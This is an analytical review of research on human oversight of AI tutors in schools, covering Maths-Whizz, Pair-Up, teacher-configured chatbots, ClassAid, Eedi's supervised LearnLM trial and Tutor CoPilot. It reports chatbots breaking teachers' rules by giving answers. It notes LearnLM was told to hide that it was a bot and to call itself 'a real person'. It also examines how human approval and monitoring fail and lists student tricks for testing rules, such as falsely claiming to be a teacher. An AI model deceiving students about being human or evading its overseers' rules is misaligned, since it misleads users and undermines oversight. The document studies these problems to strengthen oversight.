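Students benefited in the largest recent trial, though nobody knows how closely their teachers were watching. In *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues (2026) tested Maths-Whizz, an online tutor with live reports for teachers, with 10,369 pupils aged 6 to 10 in 63 English primary schools. They randomly assigned each school to use it in either Years 2 and 4 or Years 3 and 5, so every school had both users and a comparison group.

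Pupils with access to Maths-Whizz made about one month's extra progress over the year (0.08 SD), and those eligible for free school meals made about two months' (0.14 SD). These figures come from *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring Programme*, a summary by the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that commissioned the trial. The gains are small but useful for a programme that costs around £22 per pupil per year.

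The trial protocol by Sahasranaman, Aston and colleagues, also titled *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, describes a substantial role for teachers. They could use the reports to find gaps in pupils' knowledge and decide whom to help. They could also change what the software did, which Lumilo's users could not. A setting called Topic Focus made the tutor follow the topic they were teaching in class, with a different lesson for each pupil. Training in the reports was a single 45-minute session for the school's mathematics lead, which class teachers joined if they were available.

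It is much less clear how much teachers used these powers. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring* reports that 93% of surveyed teachers were satisfied and that pupils used the software for an average of 32 minutes a week, below the recommended 45 to 60. It gives no figures for how often teachers opened a report or switched on Topic Focus. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for those figures, since a teacher may like a program because it keeps pupils busy without needing the teacher's attention.

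Aston and colleagues suggest that the gain came from features such as adaptive teaching, immediate feedback and game-like lessons, which work even if the teacher never reads the reports. Extra time may also have contributed, since pupils used Maths-Whizz on top of their usual mathematics lessons. The trial compared the whole package with ordinary teaching, so it can't separate the effect of the reports from the effect of the tutor. The reports may have changed teaching in some schools but not in others, which the average result would not show.

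A school that buys Maths-Whizz because of this trial therefore has good evidence that its pupils will learn a little more, but not that its teachers will notice when the tutor works badly for a pupil. Evaluators could cheaply collect some of this evidence by logging when teachers open reports and change settings, and publishing those figures beside the pupils' 32 minutes. The logs would not show whether teachers understood what they saw, so evaluators would also need to visit some classrooms, as the Dutch observers did.

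## Pair-Up and classroom chatbots: deciding in advance what the software may do

Teachers could change what Maths-Whizz taught, but nobody reported how often they did. Teachers' choices are better documented for Pair-Up, a research tool that helps a teacher decide when students should switch from working alone to working with a partner. The software suggests pairs, the teacher decides, and the logs record how often the teacher's decisions matched the suggestions.

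A teacher can make a dozen such decisions in a lesson, but a chatbot talking to thirty students produces far too many replies for the teacher to decide on each one. The teacher therefore usually writes instructions for the chatbot beforehand, though checking that it follows them is harder than writing them.

### Who proposes a pair and who decides

Students start by working alone in Lynnette, the equation tutor used with Lumilo. The teacher's screen shows a card for each student with the software's estimate of the student's skills and indicators such as idle, misuse or many errors. When the teacher pairs two students, one becomes the Solver, who works on the equations. The other becomes the Tutor, who marks the Solver's steps right or wrong and gives hints by chat. The software coaches the Tutor but gives the Solver no direct help.

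| Decision | What the software does | What the teacher does |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to pair | Highlights possible Solvers and Tutors | Accepts, ignores or replaces the suggestion |
| How to choose suggestions | Offers random pairs or pairs with different knowledge | Picks the method |
| What the pair works on | Supplies the assignments | Chooses one |
| When to start | Nothing | Starts the pair at any time |
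| When to stop | Ends the pairing when the assignment is finished | Can end it sooner |

Students had no part in these decisions. Teachers could not let the Tutor and Solver swap roles during an assignment. Each pair also had to work on new problems, although one teacher wanted partners to work on the problem where a student was already stuck.

In *Pair-Up*, Yang, Echeverria and colleagues (2023) tried the tool with five teachers and 199 students at a suburban American school, in 22 sessions of about 35 minutes. Students worked together 210 times and spent about a quarter of their time with a partner. Teachers followed the software's suggestions in 48% of pairings, ranging from 23% for one teacher to 86% for another. But 18% of the suggestions they followed were random, so that part of the agreement isn't evidence that they trusted the software's judgement. They followed a suggestion based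 on students' knowledge in about 39% of pairings.

When teachers rejected a suggestion, they often had information the software lacked. One teacher considered changing a pair because the two students didn't get along. Another hardly used the suggestions because he had taught the class for a long time and preferred to weigh everything himself.

Cognitive Tutor carries out its own decision unless the teacher steps in, but Pair-Up does nothing until the teacher acts, so a student the teacher overlooks keeps working alone. Twenty students never had a partner. On their first try at a step, they made an error or asked for a hint 23% of the time, compared with 15% for the others. The students left out were therefore struggling more on average, even though teachers said they wanted to pair struggling students with stronger ones.

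That difference is only just statistically significant on the usual two-sided test, and the paired students may have made fewer errors because a partner helped them. Teachers also had some good reasons to leave a student unpaired, such as the student's own preference. But Yang and colleagues warn that students with a reputation for not working well with others may miss out. A list of students who have not yet had a partner would at least make such omissions visible, much like the list of unvisited students that Jin and colleagues proposed for MATHia.

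It is unclear how much the students without partners missed. Only 13% of the coded chat behaviour involved explaining or reasoning, while 44% moved the work along in ways that teach little, such as giving the answer. One Tutor told the Solver exactly what to type and added, "thats what i was told to tell you". The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether pairing helped anyone learn.

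In a survey after the lessons, 59% of students wished they could have chosen their partner, and only 14% were content not to know when they would be paired or with whom. Three of the five teachers preferred to keep partners anonymous, partly to prevent chatting and teasing.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency*, asked 15 teachers and 10 students to rank ways of sharing these decisions. Both groups' first choice for timing was a button that lets students show they are ready, after which the teacher starts the pairing. Students most preferred that the teacher choose partners and least preferred choosing their own. One feared that classmates would pick friends "and end up never doing the work". Ten volunteers on video calls are a weak sample, but to rank the options they had to weigh the freedom to choose against its drawbacks, which the earlier survey did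 not require.

### Writing instructions for a chatbot

Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Will It Teach as Intended?*, studied 27 American middle-school teachers who set up their own chatbots at summer workshops. After a 20-minute introduction, the teachers had about an hour to build and test a chatbot. They worked mainly with two text boxes, Purpose for what the chatbot should help students with and Rules for how it should behave. They could also describe its character and tone, and choose among six language models.

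The software places this text ahead of the conversation and the student's latest question, then sends everything to the model. A rule is therefore a request that the model usually follows. The paper describes no way to block a reply that breaks a rule. A mastery rule, by contrast, gives the same result every time.

In the Rules box, 24 teachers described a way of teaching, such as step-by-step guidance, and 14 set limits, such as not giving direct answers or not discussing other topics. Several teachers found the form hard to interpret and asked for examples or clearer labels. A length limit frustrated some but made one teacher stop and be more specific about the chatbot's purpose.

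Teachers checked their chatbots by typing questions that a student might ask. One teacher asked a water-cycle chatbot about the water cycle, then about another topic, and it answered only the first question. Another teacher had told a chatbot not to give answers and tested it with two models, one of which gave the answer anyway.

The researchers then scored the replies from these tests:

| What the researchers checked | Chatbots that passed, out of 27 |
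|---|---|
| Responds to the question | 24 (89%) |
| Keeps to the character and tone | 22 (81%) |
| Follows the rules | 19 (70%) |
| Serves the stated purpose | 16 (59%) |

The chatbots were better at adopting the tone teachers wanted than at teaching the way teachers wanted. Tone seems less important. According to Riahi and colleagues' summary, *Bespoke Bots* (2026) found that instructors gave a chatbot's persona lower priority than its teaching strategy and course material.

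These percentages are rough. A chatbot could pass on rules by following most of them, so it might pass even if it followed four rules and broke the fifth by giving the answer. The test for purpose may have been too strict, because a single reply can rarely serve everything a teacher wrote in that box. The results also combine all the models that teachers chose, and one of the six available was a small Llama model, probably worse than the others at following instructions.

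Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the scoring. The researchers compared its scores with human ones on 58 exchanges, rewrote its instructions and tested it again on the same 58. Agreement was then high (a weighted kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect), but would probably be somewhat lower on exchanges the researchers had not used to revise the instructions.

More importantly, no students took part. Teachers ask a few sensible questions, but students who want an answer may keep pushing for it. *PromptDecipher* (2026) reports that almost none of the teachers in a preliminary study tested their chatbots systematically before giving them to students. It describes a tool meant to make testing part of the job. The teacher corrects a bad reply in a preview, and the software proposes new instructions and tries them on a fixed set of scenarios. These tests could catch a correction that fixes one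 reply but spoils others.

Researchers often miss this stage too. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) points out that studies of teacher-made chatbots usually take the instructions as given, without examining what the teacher saw before release.

### Changing the chatbot during the lesson

However carefully a teacher writes the instructions, they may not suit the whole lesson. A hint that helps a student in the first ten minutes may only frustrate one who is still stuck after forty. ClassAid, a system for programming classes, lets the instructor switch the AI among four modes at any time, for the whole class or for one student:

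- Heuristic: the AI asks questions and gives hints.
- Technical: it explains the problem and supplies code.
- Auto: it chooses between hints and code, based on the student's questions, errors and history.
- Silent: it does not reply.

The student's screen always shows the current mode. The instructor's screen lists each student's mode and task scores, and lets the instructor open the full conversation. It also alerts the instructor when the AI in Auto mode has given technical help three times in a row, which may mean the student is relying on it too much. Other alerts appear when a student has disliked three replies during one task, or finishes a task in under three minutes, which may be too fast to learn much.

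In *ClassAid*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried the system in one 75-minute session of a university course on data visualisation. The 54 students were computer science graduates with an average age of 26, so the results may not carry over to children. An instructor and two teaching assistants ran the session.

They began with the whole class in Heuristic mode. After ten minutes nobody had finished the first task, so they switched the class to Auto. Once half the class had finished, they moved the students who were still struggling to Technical, and they returned everyone to Heuristic for the second task. In all, they changed the mode for the whole class eight times. They also reviewed the logs of 46 students, changed the mode for 22 of them individually, and helped five in person.

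The system raised only 15 alerts, and the team dealt with 12 of them. Most of the supervision therefore came from people checking the dashboard and the logs, with one adult for every 18 students. A schoolteacher alone with thirty children could probably manage the class-wide changes, but not that much reading.

Switching modes did lead to some useful conversations. When one student kept asking for answers, the instructor switched the AI to Silent. The student asked why, and they talked about the value of thinking independently. This worked because the student spoke up. In interviews with ten students, about 60% said they were more likely to turn to AI than to an instructor when stuck, mainly out of shyness. A shy student whose instructor silences the AI may get no help at all.

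Students agreed only mildly that the instructor's changes had helped them learn (4.94 on a seven-point scale). They were more interested in changing the mode themselves (5.44). One of the experienced educators Zhang and colleagues interviewed worried that students would choose the Technical mode just to get answers. Letting students request a change and the instructor decide would be close to what both groups liked for the timing of pairs.

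The evaluation had no comparison group, so it does not show whether switching modes improved learning. Two instructors rated a sample of ClassAid's replies, which were generated by GPT-4o, now an old model. They judged over 90% of both the hints and the technical replies mostly correct. They gave lower ratings to Auto mode, in which the AI chooses between hints and code. One instructor found its choice appropriate 88% of the time and the other 82%.

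But a correct hint can still reveal too much of the answer. The instructions for Heuristic mode allowed the AI to include a piece of code, and the raters did not check whether its hints left the student anything to work out.

### Full chats or summaries

A teacher can read a conversation to see what a chatbot told a student, but may not have time to read them all. In the ClassAid session, students sent 547 questions and received 1,107 messages from the AI. Reading all of these at ten seconds each would take more than four and a half hours, and the task lasted 50 minutes.

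Ma, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*, propose having a second AI read the chats instead. After a student finishes a session with the AI tutor, the second AI sorts the student's questions into types, such as planning or debugging, summarizes what the student was trying to do, and lists possible risks, such as asking for direct answers. By default, the instructor sees this report rather than the conversation.

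Six university instructors and eight students tried a prototype that contained 230 sessions from a 2024 programming class. The instructors gave it 4.67 out of 5 for saving time and 4.00 for trustworthiness. The trust score is weak evidence, because the instructors had no conversations to compare the summaries with. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries may be incomplete or inaccurate. One instructor asked for a way to inspect the details for students at risk, and another suggested letting students choose how much to show.

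Students were mostly comfortable with instructors seeing summaries of their difficulties and the concepts they had asked about. One did not want instructors to see the exact conversation or the number of questions asked, although the prototype does show the number of messages in a session. Another wanted to keep "immature ideas or incorrect hypotheses" private. This is a serious concern, because a student who expects the teacher to read every half-formed thought may stop asking questions. A third student warned that using the summaries as evidence of plagiarism would set students against teachers and discourage students from using the tools.

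These were university students looking at records under pseudonyms, so a child whose own teacher is reading may not be as comfortable. Some schoolteachers in the workshops also saw the problem. One said that parents might not want teachers "watching what my kid's doing at all times". Even so, the teachers wanted to know who was struggling and how far each student had got. They preferred a summary for everyone and a flag when something needed attention, with the option to open the full history.

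That is probably the best compromise, provided students know beforehand that the teacher can open a chat. (Alerts about self-harm or violence need separate rules.) But nobody reads a chat that the software has failed to flag, and the same AI error can make both the summary and the flag wrong, leaving the teacher no reason to look. Reading a few randomly chosen unflagged chats each week would give a school some idea of how often this happens without exposing every conversation.

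### A chatbot told never to give the answer

A teacher might type "Never give the answer" into the Rules box of a chatbot for solving equations. If the first problem is 3x + 5 = 20, the rule forbids the chatbot to write x = 5, but it is less clear whether the chatbot may write 3x = 15, suggest subtracting 5 from both sides, or confirm a student's guess. The teacher has to decide this before testing the chatbot, because otherwise no one can tell whether it has failed. A more usable rule might forbid the chatbot to state the solution or carry out a step the student has not tried, but allow it to comment on steps the student has tried.

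The teacher then needs to test it as different students would use it:

| What the student does | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|
| Asks for the answer, is refused, and asks five more times | Keep giving hints |
| Claims to be a teacher checking the solution | Keep giving hints |
| Asks for the next step, then the next | Ask the student to try each step first |
| Guesses 3, then 4, then 5 | Ask the student to put the number into the equation |
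| Shows correct working and asks whether 5 is right | Comment on the working |
| Asks what "coefficient" means | Explain the word |

The last two rows matter because a chatbot can also apply the rule too strictly and refuse ordinary help. The third row is easy to miss when reading replies one at a time, because each reply gives away only a little, but together they solve the equation.

A chatbot that passes each test once may still fail later, because a language model can reply differently to the same message. If the chatbot breaks the rule in one reply out of fifty, a teacher who tries ten messages has an 82% chance of seeing no failure. Students in the ClassAid session asked about ten questions each. At that rate, a class of thirty would ask about 300 questions and receive about six answers that the teacher had forbidden. The teacher would also have to repeat the tests after switching models,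 as the teacher who compared two models found.

During the lesson, the evidence of a failure is in the chatbot's reply and the messages leading up to it. A note that a student "asked for direct answers" describes only the student, so it would look the same whether the chatbot had refused or given in. The teacher would need an alert triggered by the chatbot's replies, with the relevant part of the conversation attached. For equations, software could search each reply for the answer, such as "x = 5", though this would miss "divide fifteen by three and you have it". The search wouldn't work for essays, which have no single answer.

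None of the tools described here has such an alert. ClassAid's alert about technical help works only in Auto mode. If the AI gave away the answer in Heuristic mode, the instructor would be warned only if the student then finished suspiciously fast or disliked three replies. The prototype that summarises chats produces its report only after the session ends. The teachers in the workshops were still being asked what a dashboard should show.

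The student knows at once that the chatbot has given the answer, but has little reason to complain. Students in the ClassAid session rated only about one reply in twenty, even though rating took just a click. The teacher can act during the lesson only if she happens to open the right chat or look at the right screen. She could then switch the chatbot off for that student or rewrite the rule for everyone. Because the student has already read the answer, the teacher would also need to assign another equation to solve without the chatbot.

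## LearnLM at Eedi: a human tutor approves every message

In 2025 the British mathematics platform Eedi tried using LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, to draft messages to students who had made a mistake. To keep bad replies from reaching students, a human tutor read each draft and approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw anything.

Tutors sent about three quarters of the drafts unchanged, and their students did at least as well as those whose tutor worked without AI. So having tutors approve messages before they are sent can work in real lessons. But the trial tested the AI and its supervisor together, so it doesn't show how much the supervisor added.

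### How a session worked

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a seven-week study at five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. The 165 students were 13 to 15 years old and used Eedi for an hour a week in mathematics lessons. Eedi's questions are multiple-choice, and each wrong option matches a common misconception. For example, the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2 is 16, but a student who loses a minus sign may get 0. If 0 is an option and the student picks it, the software can infer what probably went wrong.

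The platform first randomly assigned 91 students to written hints and 74 to tutoring by chat. Then, whenever a student in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, it randomly assigned that session to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The same students therefore had both kinds of session, and the same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers working remotely, handled both, sometimes within the same hour. This makes the comparison between the two kinds of tutoring fairly clean, although it can't show the effect of a whole term of either.

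LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. Eedi told it to ask one short question at a time, to lead students to find their own mistake, and not to give the answer. Eedi also told it to hide that it was a bot. One of the sample replies for rude students was a request to remember that they were speaking to "a real person".

When students agreed to take part, they learned that their tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in every session. This helped the experiment by keeping students from treating the AI differently. It also gave them less reason to question an odd message, so the supervisor did almost all the checking.

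### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) without any edits and changed the other 926. The researchers then sorted the changes by apparent purpose, using another Google model for a first pass and two expert tutors to check the result:

| Reason for the change | Share of changed drafts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | LearnLM asked a student with the right answer to explain it. The tutor gave the explanation instead. |
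| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant. The tutor asked how many students were in the class. |
| Tone | 19.5% | The tutor replaced "Okay" with "Great". |

Pacing was a problem because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood. One tutor described the typical student response as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Tutors also added information that LearnLM did not have. One liked to greet students she had helped before, but the model had no record of earlier sessions.

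Tutors made more changes for clarity than for tone, although the main account of the trial emphasises pacing and social nuance. By the percentages above, they rewrote about 310 drafts to make the content clearer or more relevant, roughly one in twelve of LearnLM's drafts. Most of these were correct but less useful to the student than they could have been.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. The trial's headline approval figure, 76.4%, counts both unedited messages and those in which tutors changed only one or two characters. Nearly all of these small edits deleted an emoji. But in one case LearnLM had asked a student, "So you're saying the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2?", and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. That edit corrected one of the five factual errors the researchers found in the trial, yet the headline figure counts the message as approved.

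### What happened to the students' answers

The researchers measured whether students got the same question right on a second try, whether they got any later question in the unit right, and whether they got the first question of the next unit right. The brackets below show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true figure if the statistical model is right.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised | LearnLM minus human tutor |
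|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% [63.8, 66.9] | 91.2% [88.5, 93.6] | 93.0% [90.4, 95.3] | +1.8 points [−1.7, +5.4] |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% [85.7, 88.0] | 94.9% [92.6, 96.8] | 95.4% [93.1, 97.1] | +0.4 points [−2.5, +3.3] |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% [54.2, 58.2] | 60.7% [55.8, 65.4] | 66.2% [61.1, 71.2] | +5.5 points [−1.4, +12.4] |

Success on the second try is weak evidence of learning, because the student has just spent several minutes discussing that question. The next unit is a better test, since it covers a new topic and the student starts it without help. On that test, students tutored by the supervised AI did 5.5 points better than students tutored by humans alone, but the uncertainty interval runs from a small disadvantage to a large advantage. The researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. That is encouraging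 for a first study, but Eedi went further in its press release, announcing that supervised AI tutoring "outperforms" human-only support.

Two choices in the analysis may have biased the results. The researchers counted only students who started the next unit on the same day, which covered 70% of the LearnLM sessions and 75% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. If LearnLM sessions took longer, slower students may have run out of time more often after them, which would make the AI look better than it was. When students cancelled a tutoring session before the first message arrived, the researchers counted them as having received a hint. Impatient students probably cancel more, so this may exaggerate the benefit of tutoring over hints.

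According to Eedi's newsletter, Bibi Groot, who led the research for Eedi, thinks LearnLM may have done better because it made students find their misconceptions themselves, while the experienced human tutors tended to spot and fix them quickly. If she is right, the supervisors' most common edit is harder to judge, because it usually cut LearnLM's questioning short. These edits may have stopped students from giving up in frustration, but they may also have removed some of what made the AI effective.

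### How much did supervision add?

To answer this, the researchers would have needed sessions in which LearnLM's drafts went straight to students, and they had none. That caution was reasonable with a new tool and children as subjects, but it means nobody can tell how much of the results came from the drafts and how much from the tutors' edits. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* nevertheless conclude from the trial that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own", although the trial did not test LearnLM without a tutor approving its messages. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that, in a different study, AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

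A future trial could test whether tutors' edits improve learning while still having a tutor check every message. Tutors could edit drafts freely in half the sessions and only block wrong or unsafe drafts in the other half. Any difference in learning would then come from the edits for pacing, clarity and tone, which made up nearly all the work tutors did in the Eedi trial.

The approval rate doesn't settle the matter either, since tutors might have left 74.4% of drafts unedited because the drafts were good or because they had tired of reading them closely. They changed about a quarter of the drafts, so they were paying some attention. But a tutor can notice at a glance that a message has too many emojis and still miss that it refers to the wrong answer. The published results also don't show whether tutors approved more drafts, or approved them faster, over the weeks.

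The platform could test tutors' vigilance directly by occasionally showing them a draft with a deliberate mistake, recording whether they caught it, and blocking the message if they missed it. Eedi did not do this, so we don't know what share of mistakes its tutors would catch.

The safety figures have a related gap. The researchers report no harmful messages and five factual errors, or 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. But according to the methods section and Appendix E, the tutors who later looked for errors reviewed only the 926 drafts that somebody had changed. The five errors are therefore five in 926, and a supervisor had already dealt with all of them. The researchers included the 2,691 approved messages in the total without checking them, so any error a supervisor missed in those messages would have reached the student and not been counted.

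The number of errors that reached students undetected depends on how alert the tutors were. If they caught four out of every five errors, about one more reached a student. If they caught only one in five, about twenty did, or 0.7% of the approved messages. The published data are consistent with both estimates. Most of the known errors were also easy to miss, because the drafts were fluent and the tutor had to compare them with what the student had said. One LearnLM draft mentioned three numbers when there were two, and another gave a student's answer as "Certain" when the student had chosen "Impossible".

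Checking 300 randomly chosen approved messages would not take long, and if none contained errors, the true error rate would very likely be below 1%. LearnLM was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes. But when mistakes are rarer, a tutor has to read more correct drafts before finding one, which probably makes it harder to keep reading closely.

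The trial also provides little evidence about class teachers. The supervisors were remote tutors whose job during those hours was to chat with students. They knew the question and the likely misconception, but often didn't know the student, and they couldn't see whether she was upset or talking to a friend. The class teacher could have seen this but did not approve the messages. At Eedi, someone outside the school therefore decided what the AI sent, which may be sensible but is different from keeping the child's own teacher in charge.

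### The price of reading everything

Eedi's tutors liked the arrangement. Asked for LearnLM's most useful feature, 14 of the 17 chose being able to support several students at once. One said she became disappointed when a session came without AI suggestions. (A small group of sceptics worried about how their role was changing, according to Eedi's newsletter.)

The real saving in labour seems modest. After the trial, the researchers ran a simulation in which six tutors played students and six others tutored them. A new chat started every minute until the tutor pressed a help button or left a student waiting more than a minute.

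| | Human tutor alone | Supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Chats at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Average length of a chat | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Chats per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per chat | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Tutors could handle 50% more chats at once, but each chat took longer, so they finished only 16% more per hour. These figures also describe tutors at the limit of what they could manage. Tutors working at that pace all day would probably read less carefully, so the realistic gain may be even smaller.

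The tutor's time accounts for almost the whole cost, since LearnLM itself cost less than half a penny per chat. A company could cut its costs by more than 99% by removing the approval step, so it would have a strong reason to do so once the drafts seemed good enough. A school that relies on approval should ask how long the supplier intends to keep the approval step.

### A second trial with the same safeguard

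Eedi began a larger trial in April 2026, again with Google DeepMind. Eedi's *Launched* gives the number of students as 1,525, in Years 8 to 10 at ten UK schools. There are four groups:

- Written and video material, with practice questions.
- An AI tutor that knows the question and the likely misconception.
- The same AI tutor with information about the student's past work as well.
- A human tutor working without AI.

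A human tutor still reviews every AI message, but this trial improves on the first in other ways. According to its public registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), each student stays in one group throughout, so effects can build up over a term. The main outcome is STAR Maths, another company's standardised test, which is a tougher measure than the next question on Eedi's own platform. Tutors switch between groups from day to day, which should keep a few especially good tutors from giving one group an advantage.

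The plan gives priority to comparing the two AI groups, to find out how much the student's history helps. The comparison could also show whether tutors edited drafts in 2025 partly because LearnLM lacked that history. If so, they should need to edit fewer when it has the student's record. But there is again no group without approval, so the trial can't measure what approval adds. Eedi expected results by September 2026 but had not published any by early December.

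### A semester of reading an AI's chats

For seven weeks, Eedi's tutors alternated between supervising LearnLM and ordinary tutoring. A study at Saarland University in Germany followed people who did similar work for a semester, and their mood was quite different from that of Eedi's tutors.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a statistics course whose 159 students could ask an AI assistant about their exercises. The tutors read the conversations afterwards, and each had to review at least five a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

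Tutors could manage the workload but found the task repetitive, calling it "tiring", "boring" and "like a chore". One objected less to the amount of time it took than to spending time "for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. They also couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything, and for the first two months it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect the assistant.

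The tutors also didn't know exactly what they were supposed to enforce. One noticed having criticised something in one chat and then taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no screen design can fix this, and that someone responsible for the course has to decide how the assistant should behave, because otherwise whoever happens to be reading decides. Eedi gave its tutors a simple standard, which was to revise a draft until they would be happy to send it as their own. But the seventeen tutors may have disagreed about when to stop asking a student questions, and the trial's results don't include how often they agreed.

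The work felt worthwhile when tutors thought they were improving the assistant for future students or learning something useful themselves. One called correcting its misbehaviour "a dopamine hit". In the ninth week the researchers introduced six changes to give tutors more of this:

| Change | What came of it |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to read | Tutors valued it highly and used it to find more interesting chats |
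| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created "a sense of community" |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Tutors liked them but wanted them sooner and more often |
| A way to save a conversation for later | Tutors made little of it, though one used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Messages to students | Some tutors used them to correct specific problems, but students could not reply |
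| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback | It made the purpose clearer, and tutors wanted such changes continuously |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their ability to master the task higher. But they remained unsure whether their feedback mattered, and all but one rated the work's connection to other people the same as before or lower. Perhaps the new features made them notice what was missing. These results are tentative because they come from only eight tutors and about three weeks of use.

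The filter made the work more tolerable by letting tutors pick the chats they found stimulating, but this is a drawback for oversight because a serious mistake can just as easily be in a dull chat. At the required minimum, the tutors would have reviewed about 480 conversations over twelve weeks, while the assistant had 2,493 interactions with students. A course would still need a random sample to learn how often the assistant made mistakes.

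At Eedi, a tutor's correction reached a waiting student within seconds, which probably explains much of the difference in mood. Still, approval could deteriorate over a longer period for two reasons. First, reading hundreds of mostly acceptable drafts is repetitive too, and Faas and colleagues point out that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight. Second, they warn that learning from an AI can make an overseer's judgement less independent of it. Three of the five tutors Eedi's researchers interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching from LearnLM's drafts. This may well have made them better tutors, but it may also have made them slower to object to a draft in the same style.

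### Tutor CoPilot: the AI advises and the human writes

Tutor CoPilot, which Stanford researchers developed, reverses the roles. The human tutor runs the chat, and the AI suggests replies only when the tutor clicks a button. It offers three, each following a teaching strategy drawn from experienced teachers, such as asking the student to explain a step. The tutor can send one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all.

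The November 2025 version of *Tutor CoPilot* reports a randomised trial with 783 tutors from an online tutoring company and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 in the southern United States. Most of the students were Hispanic and from low-income families. The researchers randomly gave 388 tutors access to the tool for about seven weeks in spring 2024. At the end of a session, students took a short test, called an exit ticket, that they had to pass to move on to the next topic. They passed in 66% of sessions when the tutor had access and in 62% when the tutor did not, a difference of 4 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 7 points.

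The tool made the most difference for weaker tutors. Among students of tutors whom the company had rated lowest, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. Among students of the least experienced tutors, it rose from 61% to 68%. Tutors with access were about 10% more likely to ask a student to explain, and less likely to send general encouragement. (The *Research Notes* from SCALE turn this into 10 percentage points, which can't be right for something tutors did in only about 3% of their messages.)

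This is a sizeable effect for a tool that tutors did not use much. They clicked on it about 2,000 times in 2,014 sessions, or about once every 85 messages. The researchers estimate that using the tool in a session, rather than just having access to it, raised the pass rate by 14 points. Dividing the 4-point effect of access by 14 suggests that tutors used it in fewer than a third of sessions.

The evidence for long-term learning gains is weaker. The researchers originally planned to judge the tool by a standardised end-of-year test, which showed no significant improvement. They made exit tickets the main outcome instead because students kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, which left little contrast between students by the end of the year. That reason is fair, but an exit ticket comes right after a lesson and covers only that lesson. The researchers roughly estimate that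 a full year with the tool might raise test scores by only 0.024 standard deviations.

Nobody has compared the two designs directly, and the 4 points for Tutor CoPilot and the 5.5 for LearnLM at Eedi measure different things. But the designs fail differently when a tutor is tired. The easiest thing to do with LearnLM is approve the draft, so any mistake the tutor misses reaches the student. A tired tutor with Tutor CoPilot can most easily type a reply without opening the tool. The student then misses out on a better reply but isn't exposed to the AI's mistakes, because the tutor wrote the message without its help.

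The tutors who gain most from Tutor CoPilot's suggestions are probably the least able to recognise a bad one. Interviewed tutors simplified replies that were "too smart" for the student, so they were considering whether the replies suited the student. The trial did not set out to measure how often tutors passed on a mistaken suggestion. Eedi, by contrast, relied on qualified teachers, who are better placed to catch errors but are expensive and hard to find in large numbers.

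### Where the evidence is strongest

Stanford's SCALE Initiative, which researches education, has reviewed this field twice in 2026. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. They conclude that AI support for human tutors can improve teaching, particularly for less experienced and lower-rated tutors.

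The National Student Support Accelerator's brief *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (August 2026) sorts tutoring by how much of it a human does. Tutoring by people has the strongest evidence by far. The brief rates human tutoring with AI help as promising and potentially at least as effective, though the research is still at an early stage. It calls AI tutoring with a human overseer "workable in design but unproven in effect" and says the effectiveness of AI tutoring without an overseer is unknown. It recommends using AI to strengthen human tutors, not replace them.

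That ranking seems right, but the brief gives oversight more credit than the evidence supports. It cites the LearnLM trial as evidence that human oversight keeps AI-led teaching in line with the curriculum. In that trial, Eedi's software chose the questions and supplied the misconceptions, so LearnLM's drafts would probably have stayed on topic without a supervisor. The brief also cites two American trials in which human check-ins made children use an AI reading program more but did not improve their reading. The people in those trials encouraged students rather than checking what the AI wrote.

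### After approval

Eedi plans to move from a tutor who reads every message to a moderator whom the software alerts when a conversation goes off track, according to its newsletter. A new trial appears to be a partial step in this direction. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers a study of Eedi in 28 UK schools, with about 15,000 students, for the school year that began in September 2026. The AI tutor opens a chat after a wrong answer, and a live human tutor joins when the student asks for help. The registration does not mention anyone approving messages. AI tutors in Sierra Leone and Tennessee already answer students without such a check.

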